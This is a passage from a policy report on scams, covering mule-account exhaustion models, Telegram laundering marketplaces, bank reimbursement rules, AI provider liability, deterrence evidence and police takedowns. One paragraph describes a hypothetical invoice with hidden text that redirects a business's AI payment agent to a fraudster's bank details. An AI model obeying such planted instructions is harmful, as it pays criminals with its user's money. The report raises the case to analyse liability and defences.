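Here *p* is the scammer's previous belief that the contact is a real victim, and *v* and *a* are the chances that a victim and an agent would give such a reply. If 30% of contacts are agents, the scammer's belief starts at 70%. A reply that is twice as likely to come from an agent lowers it to 54%. After enough of these replies, the scammer gives up. A scammer who is too cautious loses real victims, but trusting an agent reveals a mule account, which the model then removes.

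When agents made up 30% of contacts, they obtained an account in 23% of their conversations, and the scammer ran out of accounts after about 680 contacts. The model's rates imply that roughly 250 victims paid before that happened, or about five for each account. Scamming stopped being profitable when agents made up 55–60% of contacts. The agents collected the most accounts when they made up around 45% of contacts, because above that share scammers became so suspicious that they broke off most conversations early.

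These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, and Satyam and colleagues do not offer them as forecasts. (One of the researchers works for Cybera, a company in this field.) The percentages are less far-fetched than they look if they are shares of those who respond to the scammer. Suppose 1% of real people answer a scam message, while agents always do. Agents would then need only about 1.4% of the phone numbers to make up 58% of the conversations.

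The assumption that the scammer never recruits another mule is more serious. It can be relaxed with a simple calculation:

days until the accounts run out = accounts in stock ÷ (accounts lost per day − accounts recruited per day)

A group with 50 mule accounts that loses five a day and adds three will run out in 25 days, but if it adds five a day, it will never run out. Anyone trying to exhaust the supply therefore needs to know how quickly offenders can replace mules, and should try to slow recruitment as well as close accounts.

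### Where Huione's trade went

Many offenders buy money laundering as a service instead of recruiting mules themselves. *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, published by the British security research institute RUSI, describes the "guarantee marketplaces" where they buy it. These are networks of Chinese-language groups on the messaging app Telegram, in which thousands of merchants sell stolen data, technology and laundering. The marketplace takes a deposit from each merchant and can use it to compensate cheated buyers. Customers pay in USDT, a cryptocurrency issued by the company Tether and pegged to the dollar.

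The largest marketplace, Huione Guarantee, handled at least $31 billion after it opened in 2021. In May 2025 the US Treasury moved to designate the Cambodian conglomerate it belonged to as a money-laundering concern, and Telegram then banned thousands of Huione's channels. Payments to the marketplace fell almost to zero.

Most of the trade moved to a rival, Tudou Guarantee. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* reports that payments to Tudou had reached Huione's former level by late June, within six weeks of Huione's closure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* adds that Huione had directed its merchants to Tudou. Huione had also prepared for the move by buying 30% of Tudou in December 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026).

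Tudou closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police, and another rival, Xinbi Guarantee, took the lead. Telegram had also banned Xinbi's channels in May 2025, but Xinbi opened new ones and now handles $35 million a day. Huione's $31 billion averages roughly $20–25 million a day over its lifetime, although its trade may have been much larger towards the end. There is little sign that closing two marketplaces greatly reduced the overall business.

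Telegram has since stopped prohibiting these marketplaces, saying they help Chinese users get around limits on sending money abroad. Tom Robinson, who wrote the RUSI article and co-founded the blockchain analysis company Elliptic, replies that Xinbi serves scammers almost exclusively. He wants governments to make Telegram close all such marketplaces and make Tether freeze the wallets involved.

Pursuing every replacement was effective against pirated software. It would be harder here, because the customers are professional criminals who, unlike people shopping for cheap pills, would learn to use another app or currency if they had to. Freezing wallets still looks more promising than closing chat groups, because it takes away money that offenders have already collected, much as the loss of a holdback did.

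### Exclusion without a trial

Savage counted it as an advantage that a complaint to a card network "doesn't require a judge". For an honest business that loses its account, the lack of a judge is a disadvantage. Visa and Mastercard together process three-quarters of American credit card payments, so a seller that both refuse to serve has few alternatives.

The best-known case is Operation Choke Point, which the US Department of Justice began in 2013. Investigators pressured banks and payment processors that served industries with a high risk of fraud, such as payday lending. Critics argued that banks responded by dropping lawful customers as well, because keeping them wasn't worth the risk of an investigation. The department ended the operation in 2017.

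In July 2025 two online game shops, Steam and Itch.io, removed or hid many adult games after campaigners urged payment companies to stop serving the shops. The campaign began over games that depicted sexual violence, but Itch.io temporarily hid all its adult games from search, including lawful ones with no such content. Mastercard said it had not required any restrictions, while Steam's owner, Valve, said payment processors had cited Mastercard's rules. These conflicting accounts made it hard for developers who had lost sales to know whom to appeal to.

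BuzzFeed News found that card networks act decisively mainly when they face public pressure. Visa and Mastercard dropped WikiLeaks in 2010, after it published American diplomatic documents, and Pornhub in 2020, after a newspaper exposé. But iWorks had kept its access despite a long record of complaints. If access depends on publicity, unpopular businesses may be more likely to lose it than fraudulent ones.

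Supporters of payment controls can reply that courts are far too slow, because the mule has emptied the account by the time a judge has heard the case. This is a better answer than saying that a card network is a private company and may choose its customers, which is weak when two companies handle most of the market. The software campaign also shows that a private process can be reasonably precise. Each complaint rested on a purchase that linked a counterfeit product to a particular account, and the acquiring bank could contest the complaint. Operation Choke Point, by contrast, cast suspicion on whole types of business.

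The evidence required should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Reasonable suspicion is enough to delay one payment for three days if the bank explains the delay and covers the costs. Freezing an entire account can stop someone from paying a mortgage or buying food, and some mules don't know they are moving stolen money. A bank should therefore review a freeze within days and leave the customer access to clearly legitimate money. Closing an account permanently should require evidence about that particular customer and a chance to appeal. The strictest standard should apply to shared lists like Mastercard's, because one mistaken entry can lead other banks to reject the customer too.

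## Making intermediaries bear the losses

Since October 2024, British banks have had to repay most victims of authorised push payment scams. They now look harder for mule accounts, partly because overlooking one costs them money. This form of after-the-fact enforcement puts the loss on a company that could have prevented it and can afford to pay.

Suppose a bank's customers lose £10 million a year to scams, and a new detection system would cost £1 million and prevent £4 million of that. Buying the system would leave the bank £1 million worse off if it repays none of the losses, but £3 million better off if it repays all of them. A bank that has to repay its customers therefore has a reason to look for such a system, and the government doesn't need to know that the system exists.

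### Choosing who should pay

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should hold people responsible for misconduct that they did not commit but could have prevented. He sets four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty will deter the offenders.
2. The third party lacks sufficient reasons of its own to prevent it.
3. The third party can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the offenders prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
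4. Legal rules can induce the third party to detect it at reasonable cost.

Voice fraud easily meets the first condition, since a foreign caller is very unlikely to be punished. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because a careful company achieves little if offenders can use a careless competitor.

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a simpler test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The law should place a loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. If stopping a scam would cost the customer £300 in time, the bank £50 and the platform £10, the platform should bear the loss. Calabresi later added that a court only has to find the party best placed to compare the cost of precautions with the cost of accidents and to act on the answer, without working out for itself which precautions are worthwhile.

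The table applies both tests to voice fraud and related scams. It leaves out Kraakman's first condition, which concerns the offenders and is the same for every company.

| Test | AI provider | Platform | Carrier | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reasons to act | Some, to protect its reputation | Weak if it earns money from the scam advertisement | Weak, since it earns money from the call | Weak unless it has to repay victims |
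| Ability to stop offenders reliably | Low, since they can use open-weight models | Good for its own advertisements | Moderate, since they can rent real numbers | Good for transfers, none for gift cards |
| Cost of detection | Low for missing consent, high for harmless-looking text | Low for advertisements, high for encrypted messages | Low for invalid numbers, high for what callers say | Moderate, with many false alarms |
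| Where it may be the cheapest cost avoider | Voices cloned on its service without consent | Fake shops and investment advertisements | Calls and texts from false numbers | Transfers to accounts that behave like mule accounts |

Banks come closest to meeting Kraakman's conditions, because every bank transfer has to pass through one. But the cheapest cost avoider varies with the scam. A platform that removes one fraudulent advertisement may prevent hundreds of payments that banks would otherwise have to recognise one by one.

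### The rules in five places

| Place | Who pays for the loss | Payments that the victim made personally | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The sending and receiving firms, half each | Covered up to £85,000 if domestic | In force since October 2024, under review |
| Singapore | The bank if it neglected its duties, then the carrier, then the customer | Not covered | In force since December 2024 |
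| Australia | A bank, carrier or platform that breached its duties | Covered if there was a breach | Passed in February 2025, with duties that depend on later designations and codes |
| European Union | The bank, which can recover the money from a platform that ignored a warning | Covered if the scammer posed as the customer's bank | Agreed in November 2025, not yet applicable |
| United States | Usually the customer | No general federal right to repayment | No equivalent national duty |

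Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework assigns the loss in a fixed order. A bank pays the whole loss if it neglected a listed duty, such as alerting customers to outgoing payments. If the bank met its duties but the carrier neglected one of its own, such as filtering text messages for malicious links, the carrier pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss. Each company knows what the rules require, but the framework gives it no financial reason to do more.

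The framework also covers only phishing in which the scammer uses stolen login details to move the money. Victims moved the money themselves in more than 80% of scams in the first half of 2026, according to Chris Banks's *Banks cannot fight modern scams with fragmented data* (2026), so most victims can't use the framework. Singapore has responded more directly with a September law that lets the police order companies to share information and disable scammers' accounts, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026). CNA's *MHA proposes giving police powers to order banks, telcos to share information* (2026) reports that the bill also provided for higher fines on online services that break an existing law on criminal content.

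Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers telecom carriers and platforms as well as banks. It provides for duties on them to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. Victims can claim compensation, but only from a company that breached its duties. Claiming is harder than under the British system, because the evidence of a breach is mostly in the companies' own records.

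Under the EU's Payment Services Regulation, a bank will have to repay customers who sent money to a scammer posing as that bank. The bank can then claim the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Victims of a fake kidnapping call wouldn't qualify, because the caller doesn't pretend to be from the bank. Many victims will also lack this protection during the transition period. The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams* reports that push payment scams accounted for more than 45% of Irish payment fraud by value, or €74.8 million, up from 35% in 2024. Ireland's central bank has told banks to do more to prevent these losses, although banks often don't have to repay them.

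American federal law requires banks to repay transfers that the customer didn't authorise, but generally not transfers that a scammer persuaded the customer to make. Even victims of unauthorised transfers often aren't repaid. The Senate investigation cited by Satyam and colleagues found that the three largest banks among Zelle's owners repaid them 38% of the time in 2023, down from 62% in 2019. A right to repayment evidently also needs a deadline and somebody to check the bank's decisions.

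In June 2026 a Miami Herald report described Britain as the only country that required banks to repay victims of push payment scams. Even the British rule would not have helped Deborah Del Mastro, because her money went abroad.

### What happened in Britain

The victim's bank normally has to repay within five business days and recovers half from the firm that received the money. It may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse to repay a customer who took too little care, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, but it doesn't cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges. The consumer group Which? (2026) points out that it also excludes transfers between accounts at the same bank, which is odd because a bank that holds both accounts is best placed to notice the fraud.

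Many banks had already followed a voluntary code. In 2023 its members repaid 68% of the money their customers lost, while most other firms repaid 17%. Frontier Economics, in its evaluation for the regulator, compared the rule's first year with the period before it:

| Measure | Before the rule | First year of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | About 40,000 | About 35,000 |
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
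| Share of all scam losses repaid | 54% | 65% |

The total that firms repaid hardly changed, because they repaid a larger share of a smaller loss. Their other costs, mainly for fraud prevention and handling claims, rose by an estimated £44–56 million a year.

The 65% is lower than the 88% usually quoted for the scheme. The 88% comes from Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026), which introduced the rule, and is the share of losses that firms repaid in the first 18 months. It counts only eligible claims, whereas Frontier Economics also included many losses that the rule doesn't cover. In a PSR survey, only about two in five victims said they had recovered everything.

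The interviews give the best evidence that the rule caused firms to change. One firm that had not joined the voluntary code told Frontier Economics that the new liability led its chief executive to review its fraud controls and was "the main driver behind the investment". It introduced new detection models, held back risky payments and improved its warnings, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms that had joined the code mostly described smaller changes, except in how they searched for mule accounts. This makes sense, because they had already been repaying their own customers but had rarely paid for stolen money that arrived in their accounts.

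The size of the effect is much less certain, because other things changed around the same time. More firms began checking payee names in October 2023 and October 2024, and the regulator started publishing each large bank's fraud record. In the month the rule began, banks also gained the power to delay suspicious payments. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports that losses in the first half of 2024 were already 18% lower than a year earlier. Frontier Economics treats most of 2024 as a period when firms were preparing for the rule, which the regulator had finalised in December 2023. That is plausible, but losses would also have fallen early if the other measures were responsible. However, growing online payments and better AI may have pushed fraud up, in which case the rule reduced losses by more than the measured fall.

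Figures from the banking association UK Finance appear to contradict the evaluation. Financial Planning Today's *Crooks steal £1.3bn through payment fraud* (2026) reports that losses to push payment scams rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025. UK Finance records a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics records it when the victim makes the payment. Many investment scams in the 2025 total therefore began before the rule.

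The delay is a weaker explanation for the latest rise. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), losses to push payment scams rose by 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026, and cases rose by 25% to 138,345. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which the buyer pays for goods that never arrive, and most such buyers probably notice within weeks. Some of the increase may come from payments the rule doesn't cover. The PSR counted 6% fewer eligible claims in the first quarter of 2026 than in the third quarter of 2025, although fraud is seasonal and the two sources count differently. The first year's improvement may not have lasted, and finding out would require a second evaluation by date of payment.

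Even in the first year, the financial benefit was modest. Subtracting the extra costs from the £73 million annual fall in scams leaves £17–29 million. Frontier Economics then added £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported, and subtracted £39 million in case the rule had caused the whole rise in international scams. The result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. The rule probably did not cause the whole rise, because Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025) shows that international losses had nearly doubled in 2024, when the rule applied for less than three months. The calculation also leaves out the distress that victims avoided.

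The rule is likely to change. PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. The consultation will cover, among other things, how firms should judge whether a customer took enough care.

### Objections to making banks pay

Customers who expect a refund might become careless or invent a scam. There is little sign of either in Britain so far. Firms rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care, and 0.5% by value because the customer had made up the scam. These figures may be too low, since firms told Frontier Economics that carelessness is hard to prove, and a few suspected more false claims than they could prove. False claims may be growing elsewhere. PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026) reports a survey in which they made up 4.5% of fraud losses, about double the share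 a year earlier.

The British evidence is also weaker than it looks, because only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule. A refund can hardly make people careless if they have never heard of it, so carelessness could increase as awareness spreads. Refusing refunds to grossly negligent customers would limit this. *Man lost S$3,800 in card phishing scam after clicking on TikTok ad* (CNA, 2026) describes a Singapore tribunal that took this approach with a man who had ignored repeated warnings from his bank. A stricter standard would punish ordinary victims, because skilled scammers prepare them to disregard warnings.

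Over-blocking is a more serious concern. A bank that has to pay for missed fraud, but not for the trouble it causes honest customers, will delay too many payments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a £1,000 transfer costs the bank £2 and the customer £20 in inconvenience, and that a delay always stops a scam. Under the British split, the victim's bank would pay £500 if the transfer were fraudulent, so it gains from a delay whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 0.4%. For society as a whole, a delay costs £22 and prevents a £1,000 loss, so it is worthwhile only above 2.2%. The bank would therefore delay payments with a fraud risk between 0.4% and 2.2%, which it should let through.

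Frontier Economics found that extra checks mostly affected riskier payments and that use of instant transfers kept growing. It did not estimate the cost of the inconvenience, but the regulator had earlier estimated that delays and other friction would cost £6–25 million a year. Subtracting this from the £17–29 million would give a result between a loss of £8 million and a gain of £23 million.

The same pressure can lead banks to freeze too many accounts. CNA's *Victor Lye on Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) covers a parliamentary speech in Singapore about people who lose access to basic banking when their accounts are frozen. Van Loo (2020) argues more broadly in *The New Gatekeepers* that companies that enforce the law on a regulator's behalf can greatly help a regulator with few resources, but that a badly designed system gives them unaccountable power.

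Banks will probably pass some of the cost on to customers. In Britain the extra £44–56 million is about £1 a year per adult, which is cheap insurance against losing one's savings. Banks would still have a reason to prevent fraud, because a bank that suffers less of it can keep the money or charge less than its competitors.

The same liability can be a much larger share of revenue for small payment firms. Repayments rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, or fell, at most firms that Frontier Economics examined, but at one they rose by 2.6% of revenue. The evaluation found no clear evidence that firms had left the market, though one year is a short time to judge. Some departures might be desirable. According to Plenitude Consulting's figures for the first half of 2024, scam money's share of incoming payments was 41 times higher at smaller firms than at the 14 largest banking groups. A firm that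 can survive only while victims pay for its weak controls isn't cheaper than its competitors once those losses are counted. But a regulator should check that small firms can pay their share, because a bankrupt firm leaves the loss with somebody else.

Banks object most strongly to paying for scams that platforms let through. In the first half of 2026, 58% of British cases began online and 16% through telecommunications, and each channel accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that reimbursement isn't stopping the fraud and that the largest platforms should have the strongest duties. The argument is sound, given what platforms can earn from scam advertisements, although banks also have an interest in getting others to share their costs.

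Giving every company a fixed share would be a poor solution. If a bank, a carrier and a platform each paid a third of a £100 loss, a platform that could prevent it for £40 wouldn't do so, because it would save only £33. The British split between two firms similarly discourages any precaution that costs more than half the loss. It would be better for the bank to repay the victim first and then recover the full amount from a company that clearly failed. The EU's rule lets banks do this with platforms only if they knew about the fraudulent content, so a platform might prefer not to look for it. Regulators therefore also need to check what platforms do before anyone complains. In December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect its users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026).

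### Should the AI provider pay too?

AI providers often fail Kraakman's third condition, that the intermediary can reliably prevent the misconduct, because offenders can switch to another provider or an open-weight model. The case for liability is strongest when a hosted voice-cloning service omits a cheap consent check, because the service could easily have stopped the misuse of its own product.

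The victim would still have to prove which product the scammer used. Few people record the calls they receive, and telephone lines reduce sound quality, which can destroy a watermark. Even a good recording may show only that a voice is artificial. To identify the product, an investigator would usually need a surviving watermark, a provider's archive of its outputs, or the scammer's computer.

Suppose victims lose £3,000 each and can identify the AI product used in one case in 20. The provider's expected liability is £150 per fraud, so it has no financial reason to spend £200 preventing one. A court could restore the incentive by multiplying the damages by 20, but a small company couldn't pay £60,000 for every traced fraud, and a mistaken judgment would be very costly.

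Liability could also make misuse harder to trace, because it gives providers a reason to delete records that victims could use to sue them. The law should therefore require hosted services to keep such records for a limited time, or presume that a service without them was at fault if there is other evidence that the scammer used it.

When plaintiffs cannot prove which company's product harmed them, American courts have sometimes divided damages among the makers by market share. California's Supreme Court allowed this in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) for a drug that many companies had made to the same formula. The approach would work badly for voice cloning, because the products have different safeguards. Scammers prefer services with weak ones, so a careful company with many honest customers would pay for frauds committed with a competitor's product.

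Open-weight developers are even harder to fit into a liability system, because they have little control over a model after publishing it. Making them pay for every later fraud would amount to a ban on publishing for any company within a court's reach, while offenders could still download models from abroad. It would be more reasonable to base liability on what the developer did before publication, for instance whether it promoted a voice model for impersonating people. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model for paying customers should have the same duties as any other API provider.

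Fraud victims have little recourse against AI providers under existing law. In the United States they can sue for negligence, but they have to show that the company owed them a duty and that its conduct caused the loss, even though a criminal acted in between. Claims that a company assisted the crime are also hard to win. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that offering a service to the general public, including terrorists, was not enough to make a company liable for an attack. Section 230, a federal law, protects online services from liability for what others post, but lawyers disagree about how far it protects a company whose own AI produced the material.

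From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. It also exempts free, open-source software that people supply outside a business. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove an AI provider's fault.

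The case for liability is stronger when the AI works for the victim. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* describes a hypothetical small business whose AI agent settles invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use different bank details, and the agent pays. The bank could argue that the owner authorised the payment by giving the agent permission to settle invoices. The British reimbursement rule might also not apply, because it covers payments where a scammer deceives "a consumer", and here the scammer deceived software.

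Here the provider meets Kraakman's third condition much better, because the fraudster can't choose which agent the victim uses. The victim also knows which product made the payment, and there should be a record of what the agent read and did. A sensible rule would have the bank repay the business and then recover the money from the provider if the agent lacked reasonable protection against hidden instructions. Until the law is clear, a business can reduce the risk by letting its agent pay only existing suppliers, using bank details that a person has verified.

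## Pursuing the offenders and their suppliers

Repaying a victim doesn't stop the scammer from calling someone else. To prevent more calls, the police have to catch the scammer or stop the people who supply scammers with tools, accounts and workers. The earlier calculations suggested that punishment would deter few callers, but they used invented odds. Crime research and police statistics give a better idea of the real odds.

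### Why longer sentences deter so little

The evidence doesn't support Becker's simple formula, in which doubling the sentence deters as much as doubling the chance of punishment. In *Deterrence*, a later version of his 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment does.

Some of his evidence comes from Florida, where courts punish offenders much more harshly from the age of 18. If severity deterred them, offending should drop abruptly at that age, but researchers found no clear drop. In California, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people who had narrowly avoided a second such conviction. The threat of a longer sentence did deter some crime, but the extra years in prison probably cost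 far more than the prevented crimes would have.

Short punishments work better when they are nearly certain. In one experiment, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent jail term, even a short one. Nagin infers that lengthening a short sentence deters some people, while adding years to a long one does little.

One reason may be that someone can lose a job or a marriage over an arrest, whatever the court decides. Another is that offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes, as the US National Institute of Justice (NIJ) points out in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), its summary of Nagin's review. Doubling the sentence for voice-cloning fraud would therefore probably deter few callers. Catching more of them should help more, although Tyler cautions in *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) that deterrence tends to be an expensive way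 to achieve small gains.

Most of this research concerns offenders who live near the police who might arrest them. A caller on another continent has less reason to fear arrest or disapproval from neighbours.

### How often a fraud leads to a charge

England and Wales publish unusually good data on what happens to reported crimes. The table uses the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*. Computer misuse includes hacking and spreading malware.

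| Year to March 2025 | Offences recorded | Sent to a police force to investigate | Ended in a charge or summons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1,225,778 | 50,715 (4.1%) | 5,530 (0.45%) |
| Computer misuse | 55,576 | 2,202 (4.0%) | 61 (0.11%) |

About one in 220 recorded frauds and one in 900 recorded computer offences led to a charge. For other crimes against individuals and organisations, such as theft and violence, the rate that year was about one in 16 (6.3%), according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026). There is no newer figure for fraud because the police suspended the data while moving to a new reporting system.

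The percentages are approximate. The Home Office can't link a fraud charge to the original report, so some of the charges concern frauds from earlier years. Banks and a fraud-prevention body supplied about three-quarters of the fraud records, but even if every charge had come from the 299,046 frauds that the public reported, the rate would still be under 2%. Some of the frauds also happened offline, although Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) estimated in 2022 that computers were involved in about 80%. But many victims never report a fraud, so the true chance of a charge is lower.

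The police send a case for investigation only if it has a viable lead, and fraudsters who work anonymously from abroad leave few. Even when the police have a suspect, they often lack the evidence to proceed. This happened in 13,026 fraud cases in which the victim was willing to support the case, more than twice the number that ended in a charge.

The caller in the earlier invented example had five victims per batch of calls. If all five reported the fraud and each report had a 0.45% chance of leading to a charge, the caller's risk would be about 2.2% per batch instead of the 0.1% assumed. The penalty needed to deter the caller would fall from $14.5 million to about $650,000, which is still more than most callers could pay.

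The risk also accumulates with each fraud. At the same rate, someone who committed 100 frauds would have a 36% chance of facing at least one charge. However, this rate is an average. A swindler in Leeds who uses his own bank account probably runs a much higher risk, and a caller in a foreign scam centre runs almost none.

### The cloned president in New Hampshire

One AI case shows how much enforcement can achieve when the offender is easy to find. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a voice like President Joe Biden's told them to save their vote for November.

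The FCC describes the scheme in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. An acquaintance who worked as a street magician used ElevenLabs software to turn it into audio for $150. Voice Broadcasting then placed 9,581 calls through the equipment of a related company, Life Corp. The calls displayed the phone number of a former state party chair who was running a campaign for Biden and knew nothing about them. Lingo Telecom, a carrier, put some of the calls on the telephone network.

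Investigators traced the calls back along the same route. An industry group identified Lingo, which named Life Corp, which named Voice Broadcasting and its client. The investigators had Kramer's name within 17 days because every company knew its own customer.

On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also cover voices generated by AI. But it fined Kramer under a different law, which bans sending misleading caller identification with intent to cause harm. The false number would have been just as illegal if he had hired a human impressionist, so the FCC did not have to prove how the voice was made.

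Fortune (2024) reported that this was the first fine the FCC had proposed in a case involving generative AI. The various proceedings ended as follows:

| Target | Proceeding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lingo Telecom | FCC fine, originally proposed at $2 million | Agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million |
| Kramer | FCC fine of $6 million | Was refusing to pay in December 2025 |
| Kramer | State criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquitted on all charges in June 2025 |
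| Kramer | Civil suit by the League of Women Voters | Ordered in November 2025 to pay three voters $22,500, and refused |

WBUR (2024), a Boston radio station, reported the carrier's settlement. The jury acquitted Kramer even though he had admitted creating the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He didn't respond to the civil suit, so the judge ruled against him by default. Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025) reports that Kramer said he ignored it because of the acquittal.

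Nearly two years after the calls, only the carrier, Lingo, had agreed to pay anything. Lingo needed to stay on good terms with its regulator to keep operating, while Kramer had much less to lose by refusing. The FCC can't collect a fine itself, so if someone won't pay, the Justice Department has to sue. Birle (2026) reports in *Supreme Court upholds FCC's ability to penalize AT&T and Verizon* that the Court upheld the FCC's system of fines in June 2026. The ruling preserves the threat to carriers, but a threat to fine someone like Kramer is weak unless the government follows it up in court.

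Kramer was also far easier to pursue than most voice fraudsters. He lived in the United States, arranged the calls by email under his own name and gave investigators an interview. A kidnapping hoaxer who spoofs a number from abroad is unlikely to do any of these things.

### Warnings and seizures in the market for online attacks

Police operations against denial-of-service attacks provide better evidence about suppliers, because researchers can count the attacks. In such an attack, someone floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services known as booters sell the attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, mostly to unskilled customers, many of whom police believe are minors. The trade predates today's AI tools, but it resembles cheap AI misuse in that many small offenders rely on far fewer suppliers.

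*Booting the Booters* (2019), by Ben Collier and three colleagues, evaluates several operations. Its data came from decoy servers, which attackers mistake for machines they can exploit and which record the intended victims, and from the attack totals that booters publish to attract customers. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many attacks to expect each week from the trend and the season, then compared the estimates with the attacks recorded after each operation.

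In December 2018 the police seized 15 booter websites and announced three arrests. Collier and colleagues found that attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), which the same four researchers also worked on, puts the 2018 recovery at about six weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied five months of traffic at an internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter quickly resumed business at a new address. By contrast, Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from well-publicised court cases.

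Warnings were much cheaper. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements telling people who searched for such services that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

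Warnings probably worked because many booter customers wrongly believed their actions were legal. Warnings might also deter a teenager looking for an AI hacking tool out of curiosity, but are unlikely to deter someone planning a fake kidnapping, who already knows it is a crime.

### What happened after the larger takedowns

The police tried again on a bigger scale on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and the authorities arrested or charged seven people. Authorities seized another 13 domains in May 2023. The NCA also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered.

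Vu and colleagues measured the effect with four sets of attack records covering two years. The table gives the weekly totals around the December seizures. The last column gives the study's regression results as percentages, adjusted for trend and season.

| Source of the count | Before | After | Adjusted fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, a network of decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot, another decoy network | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
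| Netscout, a security company (the type of attack most associated with booters) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| The booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

All four falls are statistically significant, but their size is uncertain. For Hopscotch, the plausible range is 3% to 62%. Attacks also fell significantly in the Hopscotch and Netscout data around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, so the season, rather than the seizures, may explain part of the 2022 drop.

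The reduction lasted six weeks at most. If Hopscotch's weekly count had stayed 20,000 below normal for all six weeks, the operation would have prevented 120,000 attacks, or about 5% of a year's total at the earlier rate. The seizures in May had no clear effect in any of the four datasets.

Of the 48 booters that the FBI closed in December, 25 returned under new domains, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in May returned, typically within two days, but the new sites from both operations drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks recovered anyway, because new booters opened and the two largest services survived both operations. Those two accounted for more than half of all the attacks that booters reported.

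The operation may have had a slower effect on attitudes. Vu and colleagues read 1,704 posts on Hack Forums, a popular site for novice hackers, and found more fear of arrest than five years earlier, when users had mostly mocked the police. Two operators openly gave up, and 21 others never reopened. The fake booters drew only 7,001 visits in two months, with hardly any after the first weeks.

### Ransomware gangs and infected machines

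In February 2024 police from several countries seized the servers of LockBit, then the leading ransomware gang, which rented its software to other criminals for a share of the ransoms. Vu and colleagues note that LockBit was back within a week. But its income didn't recover as quickly. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024, and that all ransomware payments fell by 35% over the year, to about $814 million.

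A likely reason is that the police had obtained information about LockBit's customers and told those customers that they had it. The gang could rent new servers in a day but couldn't easily persuade criminals that it was safe to work with. The police can't take credit for the whole fall in ransomware payments, because another leading gang, BlackCat, shut down in March 2024, and victims may have had other reasons for becoming less willing to pay.

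Botnets are harder to clear up, because seizing the server that controls them leaves the malware on the victims' machines. Vu and colleagues cite research showing that millions of computers still carried the Conficker worm years after defenders had taken over its control system. When the authorities disrupted Moobot, a botnet of home and office routers, scans for routers with default passwords declined, but not by a statistically significant amount. A police operation can't repair the machines, so their owners or manufacturers have to.

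### Raids on scam compounds

The forced-labour scam compounds of Southeast Asia look like promising targets because each needs buildings, guards, electricity and hundreds of workers, which take longer to replace than a domain name.

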